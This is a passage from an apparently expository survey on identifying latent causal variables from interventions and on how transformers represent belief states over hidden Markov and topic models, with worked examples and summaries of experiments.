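| C: vocabulary affects reading | *v* with variance 2, and *r* = *v*/2 + noise with variance 1/2 | *r* + *v* | *v* |

In all three accounts, the history mark has variance 5, the English mark has variance 2, and their covariance is 3. The marks are Gaussian, so the three accounts give the same distribution. We therefore can't tell from passive data (data collected without any intervention) whether there is an arrow or which way it points.

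If the noise were not Gaussian, linear ICA could rule out account C but not account B, which moves the arrow into the mixing function by writing *r* + *e* wherever account A has *v*. Squires and colleagues point out that this substitution is always possible with linear models, so passive data can always be explained with independent latents. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) add in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that when the mixing is nonlinear and unknown, even the independent noise terms can't be recovered.

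### How an intervention isolates a latent

Now suppose a school runs a scheme that changes how much pupils read, so that the variance of *r* rises from 1 to 4. The joint density of the latents is *p*(*r*) *p*(*v* | *r*), and the scheme changes only the first factor. When we divide the new density by the old one, the second factor cancels, which leaves

log *p*_new − log *p*_old = (3/8) *r*² + constant = (3/8)(history − English)² + constant.

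Someone with only the two sets of marks can estimate the left side. They will find that it depends on the marks only through their difference, so this difference must be the latent that changed.

In a second school, teachers assign pupils at random to vocabulary courses of different lengths. Vocabulary no longer depends on reading, and we assume its variance is still 2. The history and English marks now have variances of 3 and 2, and a covariance of 2. Since *r* and *v* are now independent, *v* must be a combination of marks that is uncorrelated with *r*, which is history − English. The only such combination, apart from its scale, is the English mark. We can also infer that the arrow runs from *r* to *v*, because changing *r* raised the variance of *v* from 2 to 5, while changing *v* had no effect on *r*.

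Both interventions are necessary. With only the reading scheme, account B would still fit, because the scheme would have changed *r* and left *e* unchanged. The vocabulary courses also have to be perfect interventions. If they only weakened the link between reading and vocabulary, *v* plus any small multiple of *r* would fit the data as well as *v* does. If they changed only the variance of *e*, they could count as an intervention on *e* under account B.

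### The main theorems

Squires and colleagues prove the general linear version of this argument. They assume that the latents follow a linear structural causal model and that each intervention changes one latent. They also assume that the mixing is linear, injective (different latent values give different observables) and the same in every dataset. One perfect intervention per latent, together with a passive dataset, is enough to recover the graph, which latent each intervention changed, and all the parameters, up to relabelling and scale. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. With soft interventions, the data generally determine only which latents are ancestors of which, and this requires that no intervention on a latent with parents merely changes its noise variance.

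The proof compares precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. If the changed latent has no parents, the difference between the matrices before and after the intervention has rank 1, as in the reading scheme. Otherwise it has rank 2. The algorithm finds the latents without parents first and then works down the graph. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the linear result to models with more latents than observables, where one perfect intervention per latent is still enough.

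Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow the mixing to be any smooth injective function, but require the latents to follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. Suppose an unknown nonlinear function scrambles the marks. Its Jacobian cancels, as in the proof for auxiliary variables, so the log ratio for the reading scheme is still (3/8)*r*² plus a constant. For the vocabulary courses it is

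(*v* − *r*)²/2 − *v*²/4 + constant.

In general, an intervention on one latent gives a quadratic function of the latents that involves at most two linear combinations of them. Buchholz and colleagues start with the latents that have no parents, as in the linear case, and show that these quadratics determine the latents up to a linear map, after which the linear theorem applies. The Gaussian assumption can't simply be dropped, because they give a counterexample for arbitrary noise. They also show that if every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

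von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the linear and Gaussian assumptions. The densities must be smooth and positive everywhere, and the latents must show no independences beyond those that the graph implies. The number of latents must be known. In return for this generality, the theorem for any number of latents requires two different perfect interventions on each latent, and the learner must know which datasets form a pair with the same target.

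The pairs are useful because a perfect intervention gives latent *vᵢ* a density that doesn't depend on its parents. Let *p* and *p*′ be the densities of *vᵢ* under the two interventions, and let *q* and *q*′ be the corresponding densities of some learned latent *zₖ*. Every other factor cancels, which leaves

*q*(*zₖ*)/*q*′(*zₖ*) = *p*(*vᵢ*)/*p*′(*vᵢ*).

The left side depends on only one learned latent. Differentiating both sides with respect to any other learned latent *zₗ* therefore gives zero on the left and the slope of *p*/*p*′ times ∂*vᵢ*/∂*zₗ* on the right. The theorem assumes that the slope is never zero, so *vᵢ* can't depend on *zₗ*. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian meets this condition, but changing only its variance doesn't, because the ratio then has a turning point.

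With only two latents, a dataset collected without interventions and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to identify them, under two conditions. The result holds if the ratio of the density after an intervention to the density before it always has a non-zero slope, and if a further condition rules out coincidences between the densities.

| Theorem | Mixing | Latents | Perfect interventions | Latents recovered up to |
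|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear model | One per latent | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth | Linear model, Gaussian noise | One per latent | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Smooth | Any smooth positive density | One per latent | Order and an invertible stretch |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Smooth | Any smooth positive density | Two per latent, in known pairs | Order and an invertible stretch |

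Recovering only the graph may require less. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable determines the graph, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown.

Experiments on simulated data mostly agree with the theory. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to tell passive samples from interventional ones. Its last layer has the form of the quadratics above. They measured success by the mean correlation between each true latent and its learned counterpart. With 5 latents and 20 observables, the mean correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. In a second test, the latents were the coordinates of balls in computer-drawn images, and the mean correlation was 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten.

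In one test in the same paper, the mixing was linear and the interventions changed only variances, not means. The latents were identifiable, and a linear version of the method scored 0.90, but the nonlinear network scored 0.05. Buchholz and colleagues attribute this failure to the shape of the training loss, which makes the best solution hard to find.

### Recovering chosen concepts

These theorems all require at least one intervention per latent, and photographs or documents may have thousands of latents. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, aim for less. They try to recover only a few chosen concepts and give up on the causal graph. A concept is a direction *a* in the space of latents, and its value for a given item is the projection *y* = *a·z*. For example, *y* might be how red an object is. (A later section covers why concepts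 might appear as directions in language models.)

The method uses filtered data instead of interventions. We start with a base dataset and keep items whose concept appears to be near a target value *b*. The chance of keeping an item falls off as a Gaussian around the target, with standard deviation *σ*. Filtering is usually much easier than intervening, but it has different effects. If we select photographs with open umbrellas, we also select rainy days, whereas handing out umbrellas would not change the weather.

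The log ratio of a filtered density to the base density is

−Σ (*yᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²/(2*σ*²) + constant,

where the sum runs over the concepts used in the filter. The base density cancels, so it can have any form. To see how many datasets are needed, take two concepts, redness *y*₁ and size *y*₂, and three filters. One selects red objects, one selects large objects, and the third selects objects that are both, with different target values *b*₁′ and *b*₂′. Adding the first two log ratios and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves

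[(*b*₁ − *b*₁′)*y*₁ + (*b*₂ − *b*₂′)*y*₂]/*σ*² + constant.

Roughly speaking, the first two filters show how far an object is from each target, and this last expression shows which side it is on. With *n* concepts there are *n* different squares, so *n* + 1 filtered datasets can always be combined so that all the squares cancel. Including the base dataset, that makes *n* + 2 datasets.

The proof also requires that, for any two concepts, some filter uses the first without the second, because a learner who only sees large red objects can't separate size from redness. The values of the concepts are then identifiable up to order, scale and a shift. To learn 5 concepts in a model with 1,000 latents, a learner would need 7 datasets, whereas the intervention theorems would require at least 1,000.

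In simulations with nonlinear mixing, Rajendran and colleagues recovered 2 concepts out of 3 latents with a mean correlation of 0.96, and 4 concepts out of 8 latents with 0.87. The R² was 0.94 in both cases. These models are much smaller than the ones that motivate the method.

They also looked at CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. A caption works somewhat like a filter, since "a red flower" picks out a subset of all images. They took computer-drawn images of four shapes (cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids), ran them through two pretrained CLIP models, and used logistic regression to find a direction for shape. On new images, the values along this direction clustered around a different value for each shape. The values from the two models were also approximately linearly related, as the theorem predicts.

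This is fairly weak evidence for the theory. Logistic regression uses labels to find a direction that separates the shapes, so the result shows that shape is decodable from CLIP, but not that training on captions singled out that direction. Rajendran and colleagues say that the observations do not explain CLIP's behaviour, because its training objective doesn't directly match their framework. Real captions may not match it either. If people mention redness more often for cars than for tomatoes, the chance of keeping an image depends on more than how red the object is.

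### A test with known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on data simulated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarisers, several sensors and a camera. The five causes are the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two polarisers. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values. Because they also chose how the causes depend on one another, the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing but not about natural causal structure.

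For comparison, they built a simulator that turns the same five settings into noise-free images and sensor readings. They then ran three methods on both kinds of data.

The first was the classifier of Buchholz and colleagues, trained on 10,000 images from the passive setting and from each of five interventions. Its mean correlation with the true causes was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. The average number of errors in the causal graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6. Gamella and colleagues blame noise in the mixing. The light flickers, the camera adds noise, and the polarisers change the relative strength of both. The theory can handle independent noise added to the observables, but this noise is not of that kind.

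The second was a multiview method, which compares groups of measurements to recover the causes they share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost directly. The problem was the network that processed the images. The polarisers' effect on an image depends mostly on the difference between their angles, and the separate angles are visible only in reflections near the edge. A network with the same architecture could learn the angles when trained with labels, so the images did contain the information.

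The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labeled with the cause that was changed at each step. It should assign a separate group of latents to each cause. The average R² between the causes and their assigned latents was only 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the largest R² for a mismatched pair averaged more than 0.6 on both. Gamella and colleagues could not find the exact reason for these poor results.

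Noise in the mixing explains the first method's failure well, but not the failures of the multiview method and CITRIS, which did about as badly without the noise. Gamella and colleagues searched over training settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods, but they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would help. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who work on such methods, they published corrections that clarify whether different settings always give different images and fix a statement about one of the scores. The corrected paper still reports that all three methods failed to recover the causes consistently.

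The theorems don't determine the order or scale of the recovered latents, so someone still has to match each learned coordinate to a human concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) gives two ways to do this with a small number of labels, one of which has a guarantee for finite samples. In one comparison, the method scored slightly below a neural network that took 100 times as much computing time. But the method relies on an earlier step to separate the latents, and that step failed in the tunnel.

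### Interventions in text and images

An intervention on a corpus would have to change one of the latents that generate the documents or images, while leaving the other mechanisms and the mixing unchanged. A photographer who keeps a scene fixed and moves only the lamp comes close to this, as does a company that shows randomly chosen customers a different price and collects their reviews. Most differences between parts of a corpus involve more than one change. News articles from two different years, for example, differ in their events, writers and style.

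*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows an intervention to change several latents at once, provided the mixing is linear. One could therefore apply the method after a network has recovered the latents up to a linear map, as some classifiers do under the assumptions in the previous section. The method still requires interventions that cut the latents off from their causes.

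Descriptions of experiments are part of the passive data. A language model can learn from a medical paper that a drug lowered blood pressure in a randomised trial, but the trial intervened on patients, and the theorems concern interventions on the process that produced the text.

A network trained on passive data may still represent causal latents, but its low error isn't evidence that it does, because all three accounts of the exams lead to the same predictions. A linear probe wouldn't show whether it does either, because the probe could decode *r*, *v* and *e* from just a copy of the two marks.

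A test under intervention is more informative. Suppose a network is trained on ordinary pupils to predict history marks from English marks. For a pupil with an English mark of 2, the best prediction is 3, since a large vocabulary suggests that the pupil reads a lot. Among pupils assigned at random to vocabulary courses, the same English mark is not evidence of reading, and the best prediction is 2. A network trained only on ordinary pupils should still predict 3, unless its input includes information about the courses and it has learned what they do.

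## Hidden topics and hidden states, and the beliefs a predictor must hold about them

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far. This training uses no class labels, shuffled pairs or interventions. But if hidden variables generated the text, the best possible predictions are those of someone who knows the generative model and updates a probability distribution over its hidden variables after each token. A network that predicts as well as possible must produce the same outputs, though it might compute them in some other way. To find out how networks compute their predictions, researchers have chosen the hidden variables themselves, trained networks on sequences generated from them, and examined the networks' internals.

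### A topic that stays fixed

Take the simplest topic model again, with one hidden topic per document. Suppose half of all documents are about baseball and half are about cooking. The word "batter" has probability 0.02 in baseball and 0.01 in cooking, while "flour" has probability 0.001 in baseball and 0.02 in cooking. If a document starts with "batter", the odds on baseball rise to 2 to 1. If "flour" comes next, the odds fall by a factor of 20, to 1 to 10, so the probability of baseball is 1/11. Suppose also that "inning" has probability 0.022 in baseball and never appears in cooking. The best prediction for the next word then gives "inning" probability 0.022/11 = 0.002.

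With *D* equally common topics, the best prediction for word *a* is

P(next word = *a* | words so far) = Σ_z *γ*(z) *p*_z(*a*),

where *p*_z(*a*) is the probability of *a* in topic *z*, and *γ*(z) is the current belief in that topic. The belief is proportional to the probability of the words so far under the topic. It depends only on how often each word has appeared, as with repeated flips of a coin drawn from the bag.

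Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the output equals this formula, so a perfect predictor acts as if it updates a distribution over topics. Its next-word prediction determines that distribution if no topic's word probabilities are a linear combination of the other topics'. This condition fails when there are more topics than words in the vocabulary, and different distributions can then give the same prediction.

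### Stored topics or running counts

Cagnetta and Christensen's small transformers tracked word frequencies before they learned the topics, and the two researchers worked out how much data each solution needs. Their model of the text has a vocabulary of *K* words and *D* topics. Each topic is a set of word probabilities drawn uniformly at random from all possible sets. The training corpus has *N* documents of *T* words each.

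The specialised predictor stores the topics and applies the formula above. The in-context predictor stores no topics. After *t* words, of which *C*_a were the word *a*, it predicts *a* with probability

(*C*_a + 1)/(*t* + *K*).

This is also belief updating, because it is exactly the right prediction for someone who thinks the topic could be any set of word probabilities. Both predictors therefore behave as if they infer a hidden topic, but under different assumptions about which topics exist.

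Within a document, the specialised predictor improves faster. The probability it assigns to the wrong topics shrinks exponentially, so it can identify the right one after a number of words proportional to log *D*. The in-context predictor must estimate all the word probabilities from scratch for each document, and its extra loss shrinks only as (*K* − 1)/(2*t*) in long documents.

However, the in-context predictor is easier to learn from a corpus. Learning a rule with *m* parameters from *NT* words typically adds about *m*/(2*NT*) to the loss. The in-context rule belongs to a family with *K*² parameters, and it becomes worth using when this extra loss is smaller than *G*, its average advantage over uniform guessing. That happens at around *K*²/(2*TG*) documents, regardless of the number of topics. The topics have about *DK* parameters, so specialisation needs around *DK*/*T* documents.

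For example, with a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, *G* is about 0.23 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so the formulas give about 17 documents for the in-context rule and 128 for specialisation. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers on corpora of different sizes with these settings. As the corpus grew, the losses on familiar and new topics first fell together, towards the level of the in-context rule. The loss on familiar topics then fell further, to the level of the specialised predictor, while the loss on new topics rose.

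They repeated this with other values of *K* and *D*. When they plotted the loss on familiar topics against *NT*/(*DK*), the curves overlapped and declined at the predicted rate, without any fitted parameters. The match is impressive, but they don't prove that the argument for the in-context rule applies to a trained transformer. Their results also concern the size of the corpus, and don't explain how a single network moves between the two solutions during training.

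They conclude that a large enough corpus ends the in-context phase, unless something limits the network or its training. But their conclusion assumes a fixed number of topics. If new topics kept appearing as the corpus grew, *NT*/(*DK*) would not have to increase, and the in-context phase could last.

### A hidden state that changes

Many hidden variables change in the course of a text, such as who is speaking or whether a sentence is inside a quotation. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is the standard model of this. It has a set of hidden states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each state has its own probabilities for the tokens. (Sentences also contain phrases within phrases, which need the tree-shaped models of the next section.)

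Suppose someone has two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. After each flip, they keep the same coin with probability 0.9 and secretly swap it with probability 0.1. An observer who hears only the results starts with an even belief. If the first flip is heads, the probability that it came from coin A is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

But the next flip may use the other coin, so the belief about that flip is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After a second head, the predictor updates this belief by the same two steps.

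| | Belief in A before the flip | Predicted chance of heads | Belief in A after heads | After the possible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Second flip | 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.919 | 0.835 |

The last column is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. With more hidden states it is a list of probabilities *η*, and both steps fit in one formula:

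*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾).

The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each starting state, the probability of emitting token *x* and moving to each state. The order of the tokens matters, unlike in the topic model. Heads then tails gives a belief in A of 0.433, while tails then heads gives 0.567, because the latest flip is stronger evidence about the current coin.

### How beliefs form a fractal

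There are only two coins, but the belief can take infinitely many values. A long run of heads pushes the belief towards 0.872 but never past it, because a swap could always have just happened. By symmetry, the belief never falls below 0.128.

The pattern is easier to see if swaps happen with probability 0.3. The belief then always lies between 0.347 and 0.653. Heads moves every belief in this range to somewhere between 0.572 and 0.653, and tails moves it to somewhere between 0.347 and 0.428. After the first flip, therefore, the belief can never be between 0.428 and 0.572. The second flip splits each piece again. For example, tails then heads leads to the range 0.572 to 0.600, and two heads lead to the range 0.637 to 0.653. Every further flip opens new gaps, and in the limit each part of the set is a squeezed copy of the whole. This makes the set a fractal. (With swaps at 0.1, the ranges after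 heads and after tails overlap, so no gaps open.)

### The first test in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on an HMM called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9, or changes to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. The HMM then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075. A belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The reachable beliefs form a fractal in this triangle, which gave researchers an unusual pattern to look for.

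The transformer had four layers and received sequences of up to ten tokens. It was trained without access to the hidden states. For every possible input, the researchers computed the exact belief *b* and recorded the 64 activations *a* in the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weights *W* and *c* that make *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b*. They plotted the fitted values of *Wa* + *c* in the triangle, and the points formed the fractal.

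A regression from 64 numbers to three can fit well by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and plotted the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

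In Mess3, the three next-token probabilities determine the belief through a linear map, so the transformer may have represented only its next prediction, not the belief itself. To distinguish these possibilities, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows that a new cycle has just started, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit is. But the observer's belief after seeing a 0 differs from the belief after seeing a 1, because the third bit depends on both earlier bits.

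A predictor of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept information that is useful only for later predictions. The regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together, since no single layer contained the full set of beliefs.

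The experiment showed that beliefs could be decoded, but it did not test whether the network used them. Good prediction also does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The linear form is therefore something training happened to produce.

### How attention builds a belief

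The exact update processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Its attention heads add up contributions from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each position separately. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) conclude that, under this restriction, attention starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one observed.

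In the coin example, adding a separate correction for each flip overstates the evidence when the flips agree. With a swap probability of 0.1 again, a head on the last flip raises the belief in A by 0.24. A head one flip earlier raises it by 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192, because the coin has had another chance to change. After two heads, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932, while the exact belief is 0.835. After three heads, the sum is 1.086, which is too large to be a probability, so a further adjustment has to lower the total.

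Piotrowski and colleagues found these two stages in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of separate corrections. The MLP then warped it into the fractal of exact beliefs. The theory also predicted how much attention the transformer would give to each earlier token. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the weight on a token *n* steps back should fall as (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, and it approximately did. The match was closest when the tokens were weakly or moderately informative about the state.

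Another prediction was about chains that usually change state. If *x* is above 1/3, then 1 − 3*x* is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign from one step back to the next. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because its weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, while those with two heads learned the predicted solution. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it connects the belief to the weights that compute it. However, Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe the MLP's step.

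### Several hidden processes at once

Natural text depends on many hidden variables at once, and a single belief state over all of them would be very large. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief has 242 free numbers. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs are enough, with 10 free numbers in total. Separate beliefs are also enough when the processes affect one another's outputs, provided that the beliefs remain independent after each observed token.

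Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether transformers learn separate beliefs about independent processes or a joint one in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five independent processes in parallel and encoded each combination of outputs as a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the transformer had to discover from the statistics alone that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its activations. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The parts of the activations that tracked different processes were also nearly at right angles to one another.

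The researchers then sometimes replaced a token with a random one. This makes separate beliefs about the five processes inaccurate, because a token now gives information about all of them or none, and an observer can't be sure which. Early in training, the transformers still used about 10 dimensions. When the noise was strong, they later added dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers favour separate beliefs even when doing so makes their predictions less accurate. But in these experiments, each process's belief corresponds one-to-one to a prediction of its next output, so the results can't show whether the transformers represent beliefs or next-token predictions.

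*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other's actions. It proves that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent. It also reports that transformers trained on such exchanges have separate linear representations of these beliefs.

### Language models and natural text

Each of these transformers was tested on the process it was trained on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six ready-made language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by an HMM, in sequences such as "F Q V F Q". The model had to work out the HMM from the prompt and track the HMM's current state. The team used 40 HMMs, chosen partly because these models could predict them well.

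The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted to the later part of the prompt recovered the beliefs with a best-layer R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Taken alone, these scores exaggerate the result, because in most of the HMM families a probe also did surprisingly well on prompts of independent random letters, which have no hidden state. The probe's target for those prompts was the belief that the HMM's update rule would assign to the last few letters. The better evidence is that probes usually scored higher still on prompts with a real hidden state. For HMMs whose beliefs contain more than the next-letter probabilities, the activations also generally predicted the beliefs better than those probabilities could.

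Balcells and colleagues then tested whether the models used the beliefs. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction moved to the one implied by the new belief, and it was about as accurate for that belief as the unmodified model's prediction was for the original. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. However, the intervention also changes the next-letter prediction that each belief implies, which may account for some of the effect. When they left that prediction unchanged and altered only the rest of the belief, the change could still be decoded in later layers, but whether it affects predictions further ahead remains unresolved.

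Strings of letters from a small HMM are very different from ordinary prose, where nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden variable to prose. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The hidden variable was the direction, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea knew the probability of every token for each direction, and so could compute the exact belief about which direction was active.

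A linear probe on a new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained on these documents, recovered the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the true direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the exact belief. But a probe on a control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first probe's score therefore comes from recognising the active direction by its effect on recent words. Only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the first transformer had learned how the hidden state moves.

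Two further results support this reading. The difference between the transformers disappeared when Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring does not help. Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each direction over that text and tried to fit a circle through the averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the first transformer but not for the controls. These results come from one ring, one set of directions and one writing model, and Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations.

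The evidence is weakest for latents that arise naturally. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches Gemma-2-9B for sets of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as expected if they represent beliefs about a hidden state. It finds 13 candidates and describes them as preliminary evidence. Features can be arranged this way without representing beliefs, in which case a position between the corners has no predictive value beyond that of the individual features.

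### Different hidden chains, same tokens

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which HMM had generated the data, but the network received only the tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences.

The coins swapped with probability 0.1 are an example. The original description is the first chain. In a second chain, the chance of a swap depends on how the coin lands.

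| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads with coin A | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Chance of keeping coin A after heads | 0.9 | 0.933 |
| Chance of keeping coin A after tails | 0.9 | 0.790 |

Coin B is the mirror image of coin A, with heads and tails exchanged. The two chains give every sequence of flips the same probability (apart from rounding in the table). If *b* is the belief in coin A on the first chain, the belief on the second is

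*b*′ = (*b* − 0.05)/0.9.

After one head, for instance, *b* is 0.74 and *b*′ is 0.767. The second chain then predicts heads with probability 0.767 × 0.77 + 0.233 × 0.23 = 0.644, the same as the first chain. The construction treats beliefs of 0.95 and 0.05 on the first chain as the second chain's two hidden states. Any pair of beliefs *v* and 1 − *v* with *v* between 0.872 and 1 also works, so there are infinitely many such chains.

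The two beliefs are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe fits both equally well, and its R² can't show that a network has learned the first chain rather than the second. We can identify the chain, up to relabelling, if we also assume that how the coin lands never affects the chance of a swap. Three successive flips are then independent once we know which coin made the middle one, so they are three views of that coin and the theorem of Allman and colleagues applies.

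Without such an assumption, the data still determine which pasts lead to the same predictions about the entire future. A predictive vector represents each such class of pasts with as few numbers as possible. The belief state of a minimal HMM is one version of this vector. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary, and for some processes the numbers need not be probabilities of hidden states. Two of the five processes in the 2026 experiment on separate beliefs are of this more general kind.

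*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows how the same ambiguity arises inside a network. The last layer of a language model multiplies the activations *z* by a matrix *U* and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. As with the rotation of factors, replacing *z* by *Gz* and *U* by *UG*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *G*, leaves the scores unchanged. Next-token predictions therefore can't determine the coordinates of the activations. If the rest of the network can compute any function of the latent, nonlinear changes of coordinates can also leave the predictions unchanged. Hong's requirement for a latent is also weaker than the requirement for a belief state, because the latent only has to determine the next token. In the process with two random bits, such a latent can omit the first bit until the second has appeared.

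### Collapsed and drifting latents

Hong then shows that a network can predict its own next latent well but tokens badly, or the reverse. In the first case, the latent collapses to a constant, so its next value is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the tokens. With the two coins, such a network would predict heads with probability 0.5 on every flip, however many heads had just appeared. A low error in predicting latents is therefore no evidence of good token prediction unless something else shows that the latent keeps the relevant information. The entropy term in Mikulasch and Zenke's account guards against this collapse.

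In the second case, the token predictions are perfect, but the error in part of the predicted latent grows. Suppose a network reads flips of a single fair coin and keeps a running total of heads minus tails, which its output layer ignores. It correctly predicts heads with probability 0.5 every time. If it has to predict its future latents from its current one, without seeing the flips, its best guess is that the total will stay the same. The expected squared error of that guess grows by 1 with each flip, reaching 8 after eight flips.

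This matters for language models that feed a hidden state back into themselves for several steps before producing a token, because their accuracy on ordinary text does not limit how far the state can drift during those steps. The running total is also an example of a variable that is decodable but not used.

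## Hierarchies of hidden symbols

A hidden Markov model has a single chain of states, but natural data often have parts within parts. A sentence contains phrases, which contain shorter phrases and then words. A context-free grammar describes this nesting with a tree of symbols. The bottom row is the data, and the hidden symbols above it are the latents. Each hidden symbol expands into a few symbols on the level below, by a rule that depends only on the symbol itself. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple grammar of this kind, the random hierarchy model, to work out how many examples a network needs to find the hidden symbols.

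### A tree of random rules

The model generates sequences of tokens, each with a class label, much as a photograph might be labelled with its subject. There are *C* labels and *L* levels of rules. Each label has *m* possible expansions, and each expansion is a string of *s* symbols. Each of those symbols has *m* expansions into *s* symbols of the level below, and so on. To generate an example, we pick a label at random and then, level by level, replace every symbol with a randomly chosen expansion of it. After *L* levels, this gives a sequence of *d* = *s*ᴸ tokens.

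Here is one example with *s* = 2 and *L* = 3.

| Level | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Label | 5 |
| First expansion | P Q |
| Second expansion | c a, b c |
| Tokens | 3 1, 2 2, 4 1, 3 3 |

The symbol c appears twice, expanding into "3 1" the first time and "3 3" the second. Swapping one expansion for the other never changes the label, so Cagnetta and colleagues call them synonyms.

Each level has a vocabulary of *v* symbols. The researchers draw the expansions at random from all possible strings, then keep them fixed while generating the data. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the label, but the learner has only the sequences and their labels.

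### Grouping the synonyms

If we knew all the synonyms at the bottom level, we could replace each pair of tokens with the hidden symbol that generated it. This would halve the length of the sequence, and we could repeat the process until only the label was left.

We can find the synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each label. Once we know that the first hidden symbol is c, knowing which pair it expands into gives no further information about the label. Since "3 1" and "3 3" both come from c, the share of sequences with label 5 is the same whichever of the two pairs comes first. Pairs from different symbols usually have different shares, because the random rules make some symbols more common under some labels. So if two pairs have the same shares for every label, they probably come from the same symbol. Grouping the pairs this way recovers the hidden symbols up to relabelling.

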